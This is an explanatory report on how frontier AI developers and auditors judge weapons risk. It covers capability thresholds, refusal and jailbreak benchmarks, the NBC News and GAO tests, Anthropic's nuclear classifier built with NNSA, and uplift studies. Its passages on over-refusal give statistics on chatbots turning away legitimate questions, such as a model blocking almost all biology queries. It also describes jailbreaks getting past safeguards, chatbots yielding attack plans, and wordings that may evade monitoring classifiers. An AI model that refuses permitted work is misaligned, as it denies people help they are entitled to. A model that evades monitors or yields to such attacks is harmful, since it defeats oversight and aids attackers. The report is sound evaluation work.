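Anthropic's thresholds first had a major effect on a release in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model it launched under the stronger protections it calls ASL-3. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models could give people with basic technical training significant help with CBRN weapons. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model could provide such help. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the older standard.

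The decision followed from a change Anthropic made to its policy in October 2024. The policy had previously relied on tests specified in advance. The new version required the company to make the case that a model was still far enough from the threshold, so uncertainty now counted against the company. The rule is cautious and lets the company act without first proving that its product is dangerous. Its weakness is that "reached" can mean either that a model demonstrated the ability or that a test was inconclusive.

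Anthropic had published its plans for the new safeguards in advance. There were to be four layers:

1. Access controls would adjust the protections to the user, with looser settings for vetted partners.
2. Classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, rescoring each answer as the model wrote it.
3. Slower monitoring would use a cheap model to scan conversations and a stronger one to examine anything suspicious.
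4. A rapid-response process would find new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers against them.

The other half of ASL-3 was security against theft of the model. Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed this part of the standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees would be capable of such a theft. The argument is plausible, but because the standard was voluntary, Anthropic could easily relax its own requirement just before it first had to meet it.

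OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High for biological and chemical risk. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution and released the product with additional monitoring.

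By September 2026 Anthropic had moved from "cannot rule out" to judging that Mythos 5.1 had reached its lower chemical and biological threshold. The public can use that model only as Fable, which has stricter safeguards. The harder judgment now is whether a model has reached the second threshold. If a later model does, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most likely threats.

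In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for the model's use in its Meta AI assistant. Meta rated a later mode of the model "moderate or lower risk" in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. On four chemical and biological tests, this mode scored within about five percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's rating takes account of safeguards, whereas OpenAI's "High" rating describes what a model can do without them, so two equally capable models could receive very different labels.

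OpenAI's most serious threshold decision of 2026 concerned hacking. After rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber capabilities, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reasoned the same way about biology a year before, but one level lower. At the Critical level, for either hacking or biological weapons, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

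### How binding the rules are

Anthropic, the first company to promise to pause, has since qualified that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February 2026 that separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever others do.

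Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for similar reasoning. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models offer the same capability with weaker protection.

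This makes some sense for weapons instructions, because blocking an answer achieves little if the attacker can get the same answer from another chatbot. But several companies can each use the others to justify weaker protection, and protection can then weaken everywhere even if no single company makes much difference. Anthropic tries to limit this by promising to report the absolute level of risk as well. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the risk report.

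The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks had become fuller but had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. Where authority is clear, it usually rests with the company. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether a model is ready. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgment. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the model it covers has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Crossing only a weapons threshold doesn't automatically trigger one.

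## How do auditors test what a chatbot will say?

A content test is the easiest to run of the tests behind these decisions. The tester chooses which threats to cover, writes prompts about them, collects and grades the model's answers, and reports the result as a rate. Anyone with access to a chatbot can do this, so AI companies, journalists and congressional investigators have all published such tests. The rate depends heavily on the tester's choices.

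### From a threat list to a percentage

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on ten commercial models. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools, so they have a commercial reason to look for weaknesses. But they describe their method clearly enough to follow step by step.

The auditors took their list of threats from safety frameworks published by developers and other organisations, and sorted it by type of weapon and type of help. They chose to imitate an attacker who is motivated and technically able but not an expert, and who can reword a request but has no specialised facilities. Imitating a trained virologist would have required a different list, because an expert doesn't need answers that are already in a textbook.

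Next, the researchers generated 200 prompts, 50 for each of the four CBRN domains. A quarter asked for facts, a quarter for an explanation of a process, a quarter for something new, and a quarter for guidance on production. Using the same number of prompts for each domain makes the domains easy to compare, but it also gives nuclear questions as much weight in the overall score as biological ones, although most developers worry more about biology. They added 180 prompts from FORTRESS, an existing benchmark (a standard set of test questions), which also covered explosives.

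They then sent every model three versions of each prompt. One was the plain request, and the other two used techniques for getting round safeguards, one more elaborate than the other. They set the models' "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the wording, to zero. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it can miss an answer that a model gives only occasionally. They reached the models through the interface that programmers use, which may lack some of the filters in a company's consumer app.

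This produced 11,400 responses. Two people labelled each one safe or unsafe, assigned it to one of eight narrower categories, and settled their disagreements through arbitration. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.87:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If both raters had called half the responses unsafe, for example, they would have agreed half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.87 would mean that they actually agreed on about 94 per cent of the responses. Such high agreement means that the raters applied the same standard, but two people can easily agree that an answer looks dangerous when a specialist would see that it wouldn't work.

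Auditors can grade a chatbot's answers with a fixed rule, a second language model, or human raters. The cheapest option is a fixed rule, such as a program that searches each answer for phrases like "I can't help with that", but it will miscount an answer that begins with an apology and then gives the information. A second language model can read whole answers and grade thousands of them in an hour, but it may grade confident nonsense as accurate, as a layperson would. Experts are more reliable, but they are slow and expensive, so testers usually show them only a small sample of the answers.

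The last step is to calculate how often the models give unsafe answers. For the 200 CBRN prompts, Kumar and colleagues found that the median model gave an unsafe answer to 33.8 per cent of plain requests, 51.5 per cent of requests with the simpler disguise, and 86.0 per cent with the more elaborate one. But with the same models and grading method, the median for plain requests was 60.3 per cent on the FORTRESS prompts that were meant to be harmful. A published failure rate therefore means little unless the tester also describes the prompts and how hard anyone tried to get round the safeguards.

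The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers between 2 and 28 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of attack, and a small model from the French company Mistral did so between 89 and 96 per cent of the time. Across the four domains, the median rate of unsafe answers was highest for chemical weapons, at 71.3 per cent, and lowest for nuclear weapons, at 55.1 per cent. All ten models are now old, so their individual scores are weak evidence about the models on sale today. But the gap between the scores is good evidence that even in 2025 a developer could make a capable model much harder to misuse than most of its rivals.

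Kumar and colleagues say disguised requests work because the safeguards match surface patterns and don't detect what the user intends. This is plausible, but their results only show that the disguises worked. In some of these cases, a model might detect the intent and answer anyway because its refusal training didn't cover that kind of request.

### What the rates mean

Testers mostly report three figures:

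- **Refusal rate** = harmful prompts refused ÷ all harmful prompts
- **Attack success rate** = unsafe answers ÷ all attempts to get one
- **Over-refusal rate** = harmless prompts refused ÷ all harmless prompts

The first two needn't add up to 100 per cent, because a model can reply to a dangerous request with general safety advice, or with something vague or wrong. Graders can differ on whether such a reply counts as a success for the attacker.

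Suppose a tester sends a model 100 dangerous prompts. The model refuses 90 and answers 10, and experts find that 3 of the answers are accurate and complete. The failure rate is 10 per cent if it measures how often the safeguards failed, and 3 per cent if it measures how often the user got an answer that might work.

If a company published the 3 per cent figure and a critic published the 10 per cent figure, readers might think they disagreed about the facts. The lower figure combines how often the model answers with how capable it is, so a weak model that refuses very little can score as well as a capable model that refuses nearly everything. If the weak model's successor is better at chemistry but refuses just as rarely, its failure rate will jump, even though nobody has weakened the safeguards. The other seven answers may also matter, since a user can sometimes repair an incomplete answer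 by asking a follow-up question.

A hundred prompts is also a small sample. Even if testers drew them at random from all the dangerous requests people might make, 3 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 to 8 per cent. The prompts are never a random sample, because testers can only include threats that somebody has thought of.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

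1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one successful answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, as before. It passes 50 per cent at the 69th attempt and 95 per cent at the 299th. If only three in ten successful answers are accurate and complete, as in the first example, the chance of getting a usable one in 100 attempts falls to about 26 per cent, and the attacker would still have to work out which answer it was.

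Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. If a model always refuses 99 of the 100 prompts on a list and always answers the other one, an attacker who keeps repeating one of the 99 will never get an answer. But a person who learns from each refusal may have a better chance with every attempt. Companies can also suspend an account after a few suspicious requests, which an automated test with one prompt per conversation doesn't capture.

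### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but would be useless. Testers therefore also need harmless prompts, preferably ones that look dangerous, to measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. FORTRESS pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. A model that refuses both prompts is probably reacting just to the topic, while one that refuses only the harmful prompt is telling them apart as its developer intended.

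Kumar and colleagues also calculated an attack success rate for the harmless prompts, and report that the more elaborate disguise doubled it. That figure is hard to interpret because a model should answer harmless questions. An over-refusal rate for the ten models would have been more informative, particularly for Claude Opus 4, because its low failure rate doesn't show how many legitimate questions it refused.

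Even a small over-refusal rate affects many people, because nearly everyone who asks about a dangerous subject has an ordinary reason. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions about infectious disease, 100 of them from people who mean harm. If it refuses 98 per cent of the harmful questions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it stops 98 dangerous requests but also turns away about 20,000 innocent ones, so more than 99 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. A developer may still think this worthwhile if a single successful attack could be catastrophic, though it would be harder to justify for a conventional crime. Anthropic evidently accepted a much higher rate of mistaken refusals when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

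The mistakes are hard to avoid because the wording of a question often reveals little about who is asking. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, gave the example of a student writing a term paper on how viruses spread in a subway car. A terrorist might ask the same question. Batalis also pointed out that scientists publish detailed materials and methods so that others can repeat their work. A model that treated all such detail as suspicious would be of little use to a biologist.

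### How the benchmarks developed

The specialists who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 made up their own questions and reported their impressions. This is a good way to find surprises, but two experts with different questions will get different results, and nobody can rerun the test on a later model. Benchmarks make tests comparable and repeatable by fixing the questions in advance. Researchers also found that a language model could write the attacking prompts, which made it practical to test with far more prompts than a few people could write by hand.

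Several of the benchmarks that Kumar and colleagues list don't test refusal. SafetyBench has more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions in seven categories of safety. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to estimate how much a model knows about subjects related to such weapons. A high score on WMDP suggests dangerous knowledge, but a model with that knowledge can easily score high on a refusal benchmark too, by declining to share it. SafeBench extends testing to models that handle images as well as text, and WalledEval brings together more than 35 safety benchmarks.

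By 2025 testers were paying more attention to disguised requests and to the drawbacks of refusing, as FORTRESS and the Enkrypt test illustrate. Kumar and colleagues complain that most earlier benchmarks relied on plain requests, concentrated on biology, and tested whether a model could recall facts but not whether it could help someone apply them. Simple refusal rates, such as the one for Meta's Muse Spark, were still in use in 2026. They are useful for comparing successive versions of a model, as long as the test stays the same.

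Auditors who run a weapons benchmark also have to decide whether to publish the prompts. Publishing them lets other researchers check the result, but it also lets developers train their models to refuse those particular prompts, which raises the score more than it improves safety. Kumar and colleagues kept their full set of prompts private to prevent misuse and shared their findings with the developers before publication. That was probably the responsible choice, but outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

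### The NBC News tests

A test by journalists in October 2025 got much more public attention than any benchmark. In NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), reporters used a single jailbreak prompt on several of OpenAI's models and got hundreds of responses with instructions for explosives and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They didn't publish the prompt because it still seemed to work on several of the models.

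| Model | Availability at the time | Result with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | Refused in all 20 tests |
| GPT-5 mini | ChatGPT's fallback model | Bypass worked 49% of the time |
| o4-mini | Older model, still in ChatGPT | Bypass worked 93% of the time |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Open-weight, free to download | Bypass worked 243 times out of 250 (97.2%) |

The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is probably the most useful finding for an auditor. ChatGPT moved users to the smaller model when they reached a usage limit, so someone could start a conversation with a model that resisted the jailbreak and continue with one that often didn't. A test of the main model alone would have missed this. The GPT-5 result is also weaker than it looks, because a model that failed one time in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 tests in a row.

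The 243 successes in 250 attempts are enough to show that the jailbreak worked on the open-weight models, where a company has much less control over the safeguards. The figure doesn't measure only weapons risk, because NBC News's examples of the harmful questions include one about defrauding a bank. It also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Batalis reviewed ten of the bioweapons answers from oss-120b and found that many individual steps seemed correct, but that they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. If an expert had counted only workable instructions as failures, the failure rate for biology might have been close to zero. Ten answers are too few to establish that, however, and a better model could have combined the same steps correctly.

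The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of them declined to answer. Their refusals show that the weakness was avoidable, but not that these models are safer in general, because different models have different weaknesses and the reporters used only one jailbreak prompt.

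OpenAI replied that asking its chatbots for help with mass harm breaks its rules, that it may ban users who do so repeatedly, and that it constantly refines its models. The company had said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release. A model can pass every test its developer thought of and still fail against a prompt that somebody finds six months later.

### GAO's covert tests

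Investigators at GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, tried to get a complete attack plan from each chatbot and then checked whether the plan would work. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to study how people could misuse commercial AI, and she has since promised hearings on the subject.

The investigators picked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 according to usage statistics. Experts helped them choose two scenarios: an improvised explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them only as Platforms A to D in the published results.

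All four produced a plan in less than 12 hours each. The plans included a method and specific targets, and the one for the explosive device also gave an exact date and time. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time with common techniques.

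A refusal benchmark and a covert test can give opposite impressions of the same chatbot. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform at first declined to explain how to build and detonate a device. That refusal would have counted as a success in a benchmark with one prompt per conversation. But the investigators continued, as a real attacker presumably would, and eventually got the information.

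The investigators checked the plans by doing their own research, visiting and watching the proposed sites, and interviewing experts, among them a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They also asked experts which parts of the plans they could safely check. During the site visits, they found some errors. One plan had roads in the wrong places, and in another case high walls would have made the targets difficult to see. The agency still judged the plans feasible. Its judgment is much better informed than a layperson's alarm, but it rests on expert opinion and partial checks, since nobody could carry out the attacks.

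ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, so the tests can't supply a failure rate. Four successes in four attempts prove that determined people could do this in the spring of 2026, and the investigators probably weren't just lucky. The tests don't establish how often an ordinary user would succeed, or which of the four companies had the best protection. They are even weaker evidence about CBRN weapons, because developers reserve some of their strongest safeguards for chemical and biological questions, and techniques that work for a conventional bomb might fail there. But the scenarios do resemble misuse that has already occurred. Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings.

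GAO remarked that the information "wasn't new". In its view, the platforms added speed by combining the information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. But the method that GAO summarizes doesn't include a control group of investigators planning the same attacks with only a search engine, so "weeks or months" seems to be an estimate, though it may well be right.

The companies' replies were fairly mild. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It wrote that "we take the finding seriously" and added that it couldn't verify the findings. Google pointed out that the investigators had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it tries to improve safety with each release. All four told the agency that they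 had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring.

Google's point applies to nearly every content test. About seven months passed between these tests and the public release of the report on 18 November 2026, long enough for a company to replace the model and its safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the test on the new versions because the agency removed specific results and model information from the public report to prevent misuse, although it shared its findings with the companies that asked.

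## How can a company test for secrets it may not know?

A company has difficulty checking a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons design, because most people who know the correct answer aren't allowed to discuss it. GAO's investigators had an easier task, since they could ask a bomb squad commander whether their plan was feasible. Without knowing any weapons physics, the company can still count how often the chatbot refuses to answer. But to find out whether a model without safeguards has answered correctly or revealed a secret, testers need secret information to check the answer against.

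### Information that is secret from the start

The US category of Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a page of legal definitions, it covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes information the government has declassified; otherwise it would cover much of what an engineer at a nuclear power station needs to know.

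Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody produces it, because it only has to fit the definition, while most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Lawyers call such data "born secret". Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that it need not come from the government or government research, and that the rule also applies to academics. Even an undergraduate's term paper can qualify, as Phillips learned in 1976.

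In practice the rule is less automatic. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary must determine in writing whether information that private persons generated without a government contract is Restricted Data, and neither can delegate the decision. So if a chatbot wrote something new and correct about weapons design, its developer might in principle hold a secret long before any official determined that it was one. The regulation refers to information generated "by persons", and it is unsettled how that applies to text from a model.

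Officials have applied the idea to companies before. A former head of the Energy Department's classification office, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, recalled that the government treated some laser fusion technology from a private company, KMS Fusion, as classified in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on isotope separation, the process used to enrich uranium, to notify it once a method had worked. That was manageable with a few firms that had laboratories and equipment, but a chatbot could produce the same kind of information in a private conversation that officials never hear about.

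Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, suggest that the law might treat open-weight and closed models differently. A model's published parameters might be Restricted Data if anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, but perhaps only the answers would be if the developer keeps the parameters private and can filter what the model says. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and testing guidance, because informal conversations with officials may work for a few big laboratories but not for smaller developers.

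### Why the answer key can't leave the building

For a biology test, a company can hire virologists to write difficult questions and mark the answers. Difficult questions about nuclear weapons, together with their correct answers, would probably be Restricted Data, which a company can't lawfully hold without government permission. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which revised the department's secrecy rules, described the number of private entities with access to Restricted Data as very small, and these were permit holders and firms working with isotope separation.

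Published material is an unreliable substitute for the real secrets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, so books and websites may contain information that is still classified. Someone with access to the real secrets must not confirm or add to such information, because even a comment can do damage. This policy concerns the open literature, but confirming a chatbot's answer raises the same difficulty.

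If a company sent the government 100 of its model's answers about weapons design and got back a list of which were right, the company would learn which statements were true. Returning only an overall score would be safer but would still reveal some information. If the company changed one answer and resubmitted the set, it could work out from any change in the score whether the original answer had been right.

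Facts that aren't secret separately can also be secret in combination. The Energy Department calls this classification by compilation or association, and the government made a similar argument in 1979 when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. An auditor who checked a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence against public sources could therefore pass an answer that the department would consider secret.

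### How Anthropic and the nuclear agency built a classifier

One way round the problem is for the government to test the model on its own premises and tell the company only what it needs to build a defence. Anthropic has done this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The work went through six steps:

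1. **Red-teaming.** In April 2024 the agency began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. It later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. **A list of warning signs.** After a year of red-teaming, the agency wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.
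3. **A classifier.** Anthropic built it from the list, to pick out concerning nuclear conversations in real time.
4. **Synthetic prompts.** Starting from examples that the agency supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
5. **Validation.** The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.
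6. **Deployment.** Anthropic put the classifier to work on a percentage of real Claude conversations, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

Axios reported the first step in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and said Anthropic believed it was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic described the other steps when it announced the classifier in August 2025.

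The arrangement works because the agency never has to tell Anthropic whether Claude's physics was right. It only has to agree or disagree that a conversation looks like an attempt to develop a weapon, which people can often judge from what the user asks for. The synthetic prompts also let Anthropic avoid handing its users' conversations to a national security agency.

However, the published test addresses a narrower question than the one the red team began with. It measures how well the classifier recognises made-up conversations of the kinds the agency had in mind, not how much Claude could help someone who wanted a bomb. The red team may well know more about that, but Anthropic did not disclose the team's findings. They can't be inferred from the decision to build a classifier either, because a company might build one after an alarming result or simply as a precaution.

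### What the published figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. The company did not say how many prompts were harmful, but the three figures are enough to work it out. All the mistakes were missed harmful prompts. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

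5.2% × h = 3.8%, so h ≈ 73%

In nearly three quarters of the test prompts, someone was apparently trying to develop nuclear weapons, so a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 per cent for accuracy. In real traffic, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb, a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate. The 96.2 per cent accuracy figure is therefore the least useful of the three.

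The most reassuring result is that the classifier flagged no harmless prompts, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many harmless prompts were tested. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

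When a test finds no errors in n attempts, a common rule of thumb is that the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 81 prompts, that is 3.7 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, but 81 prompts are too few to show that. The calculation also assumes that the prompts were a random sample of the harmless things people ask about nuclear subjects, but Anthropic says they were clear examples.

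As with over-refusal, even a small error rate matters when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the classifier reads a million conversations, ten of which are harmful. At a detection rate of 94.8 per cent, it should catch nine or ten of them. The share of its flags that are correct is:

correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags)

| Assumed false-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
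|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 9 or 10 | About 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 9 or 10 | About 10 | About 1 in 2 |

At the false-positive rate in the top row, reviewers would have to read thousands of innocent conversations for each one that mattered. To show that the classifier's rate was as low as the one in the bottom row, Anthropic would have needed to run it on about 300,000 harmless test prompts without a single error.

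The top row is too pessimistic because most of the million conversations would be about recipes, homework or software, and a nuclear classifier is unlikely to mistake many of them for weapons work. The 3.7 per cent false-positive rate comes from harmless test prompts about nuclear subjects. If only 1,000 of the million conversations were about anything nuclear, and the classifier made no mistakes on the rest, that rate would produce about 37 false flags. Roughly one flag in five would then be correct, which a second review could manage. A company deciding whether to adopt such a classifier would want separate false-positive rates for nuclear conversations and for all others.

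Somebody who wants a weapon will probably ask more than once, which gives both the attacker and the monitor more chances to succeed. If the classifier had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of missing each conversation, it would miss three in a row only about once in 7,000 times. But a person who has found a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise may escape detection every time. The test prompts were based on the same indicators as the classifier, so they are weak evidence of how well it would detect disguised requests.

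Detection also depends on how much traffic the classifier monitors, and Anthropic did not give the percentage it monitored at launch. If it was a tenth, the classifier would have caught at most about one harmful conversation in ten, however well it did on the test.

### False alarms in real use

Anthropic took the test result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, the classifier flagged some real conversations that were only about those events.

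A second stage of review cleared the flagged conversations. In this stage, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, another system looks at several flagged conversations together for more context. A question about enrichment might look suspicious on its own, but many similar questions in the week of a crisis seem to come from people following the news.

False alarms of this kind cluster, so an average error rate can understate the problem. A news event prompts many people to ask about the same subject on the same day, and a classifier that misjudges one of their questions is likely to misjudge many. The second stage has to clear these false alarms without also clearing a real attempt that arrives at the same time. Anthropic published no error rate for that stage, so outsiders can't calculate how well the two stages work together.

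The company also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of its own red-teamers had sent Claude as part of their routine work. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers didn't know the classifier was running and weren't trying to test it. But they were professionals writing openly alarming requests, and an attacker would have more reason to be discreet. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also notes that it can be hard to tell a nuclear researcher from a would-be bomb-maker.

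### Can a model give away a secret it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, criticised the premise of the exercise in Wired in 2025. According to the institute's summary, she considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

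If a red team questions a model for a year without getting any secrets, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have had none to reveal. Testing the model without its safeguards would help separate these explanations, but the findings are unpublished, so the public can't tell which is right.

It is less convincing as a reason to do without the classifier, partly because nobody at a private company can be sure that a model's training data contained no secrets. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, some of which may be Restricted Data that leaked years ago and is still classified. They can't reliably filter it out, since the officials who could identify it may not confirm what it is.

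A model might also work out a secret from unclassified material. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no classified documents, but they produced a design that Livermore took seriously. Zhang and Henderson worry that AI systems could reconstruct nuclear secrets by using tools to do scientific research, which would depend less on their training data. It is hard to say how likely this is for weapons design, because designers have relied so much on test explosions and on each other.

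The classifier is also useful even if Khlaaf is right about the model. Because it labels conversations, it can flag a person who seems to be trying to develop a weapon, even when the model's answers are worthless. That person may also be getting help elsewhere. The classifier doesn't need to protect any secrets to serve this purpose, but it must produce few enough false alarms that the few worrying users can still be found.

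### Other companies and agencies in 2026

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, Anthropic still seems to be the only developer that has publicly described building a nuclear classifier with the agency.

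Other companies have more general agreements with the government. Five developers now give unreleased models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*, checks them for national security risks. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but the Energy Department has authority over Restricted Data, so an agreement with the centre doesn't by itself give weapons designers access to a model. OpenAI also has a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department, but its stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery.

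Anthropic's arrangement became uncertain in 2026. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The dispute was about military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement, while the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use for every lawful purpose. An agency spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, but did not mention the nuclear tests (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

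Anthropic can keep running the classifier on its own traffic whatever the government decides. But new rounds of red-teaming require the agency to use Claude, and without them the list of indicators would gradually fall behind what newer models can do. Because the safeguard depends on voluntary cooperation, it can lose half of its expertise over a dispute unrelated to nuclear proliferation.

### What the government gives away

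Closer cooperation risks leaving sensitive information with the companies. That risk was fairly small in the classifier project, where Anthropic received a curated list, some example prompts and the agency's opinion of its labels. But the list describes what the government finds suspicious, so anyone who obtained it could learn what to avoid. Each additional company that receives it makes a leak a little more likely.

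Some newer projects involve much more data. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes $150 million of federal funding, available through 2026, for the national laboratories to develop AI models with industry. The laboratories hold decades of archived scientific data that could help train these models. Work has begun at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three NNSA laboratories. The NNSA has asked AI developers and others for advice on building classified AI and preparing data for training.

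Whether this is dangerous depends on what happens to the data. The NNSA says Los Alamos already runs commercial frontier models on a classified system. Using a model there doesn't change its parameters, but training one on weapons data does, and anyone who stole the trained model might be able to extract the secrets. Khlaaf's objection would no longer apply, because the model would have learned real secrets. Much of the archived data is probably ordinary science, and a laboratory could keep a model trained on the rest inside its own classified network. The developer's public chatbot would then be no more dangerous than before, as long as nobody reused the data or the trained parameters to build it.

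## Do the answers make a novice more capable?

In a controlled uplift study, researchers give the same task to two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and compare how well they do. Researchers had published roughly ten such studies by the end of 2026, nearly all on biology.

### How an uplift study works

Suppose 40 out of 100 novices with a chatbot write an attack plan that an expert considers workable. If 38 out of 100 novices with ordinary internet access do the same, the chatbot added very little. If only 5 do, the chatbot made success eight times as likely. The chatbot's answers could be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell how much it helped just by reading them.

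Researchers usually recruit people with little training in the subject, since the main fear is that a chatbot will help those who couldn't manage alone. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the chatbot, because people who chose to use it might also be more able or diligent. Both groups get internet access and the same amount of time. Experts then score the results without knowing who had the chatbot, so that their opinions about AI don't affect the scores.

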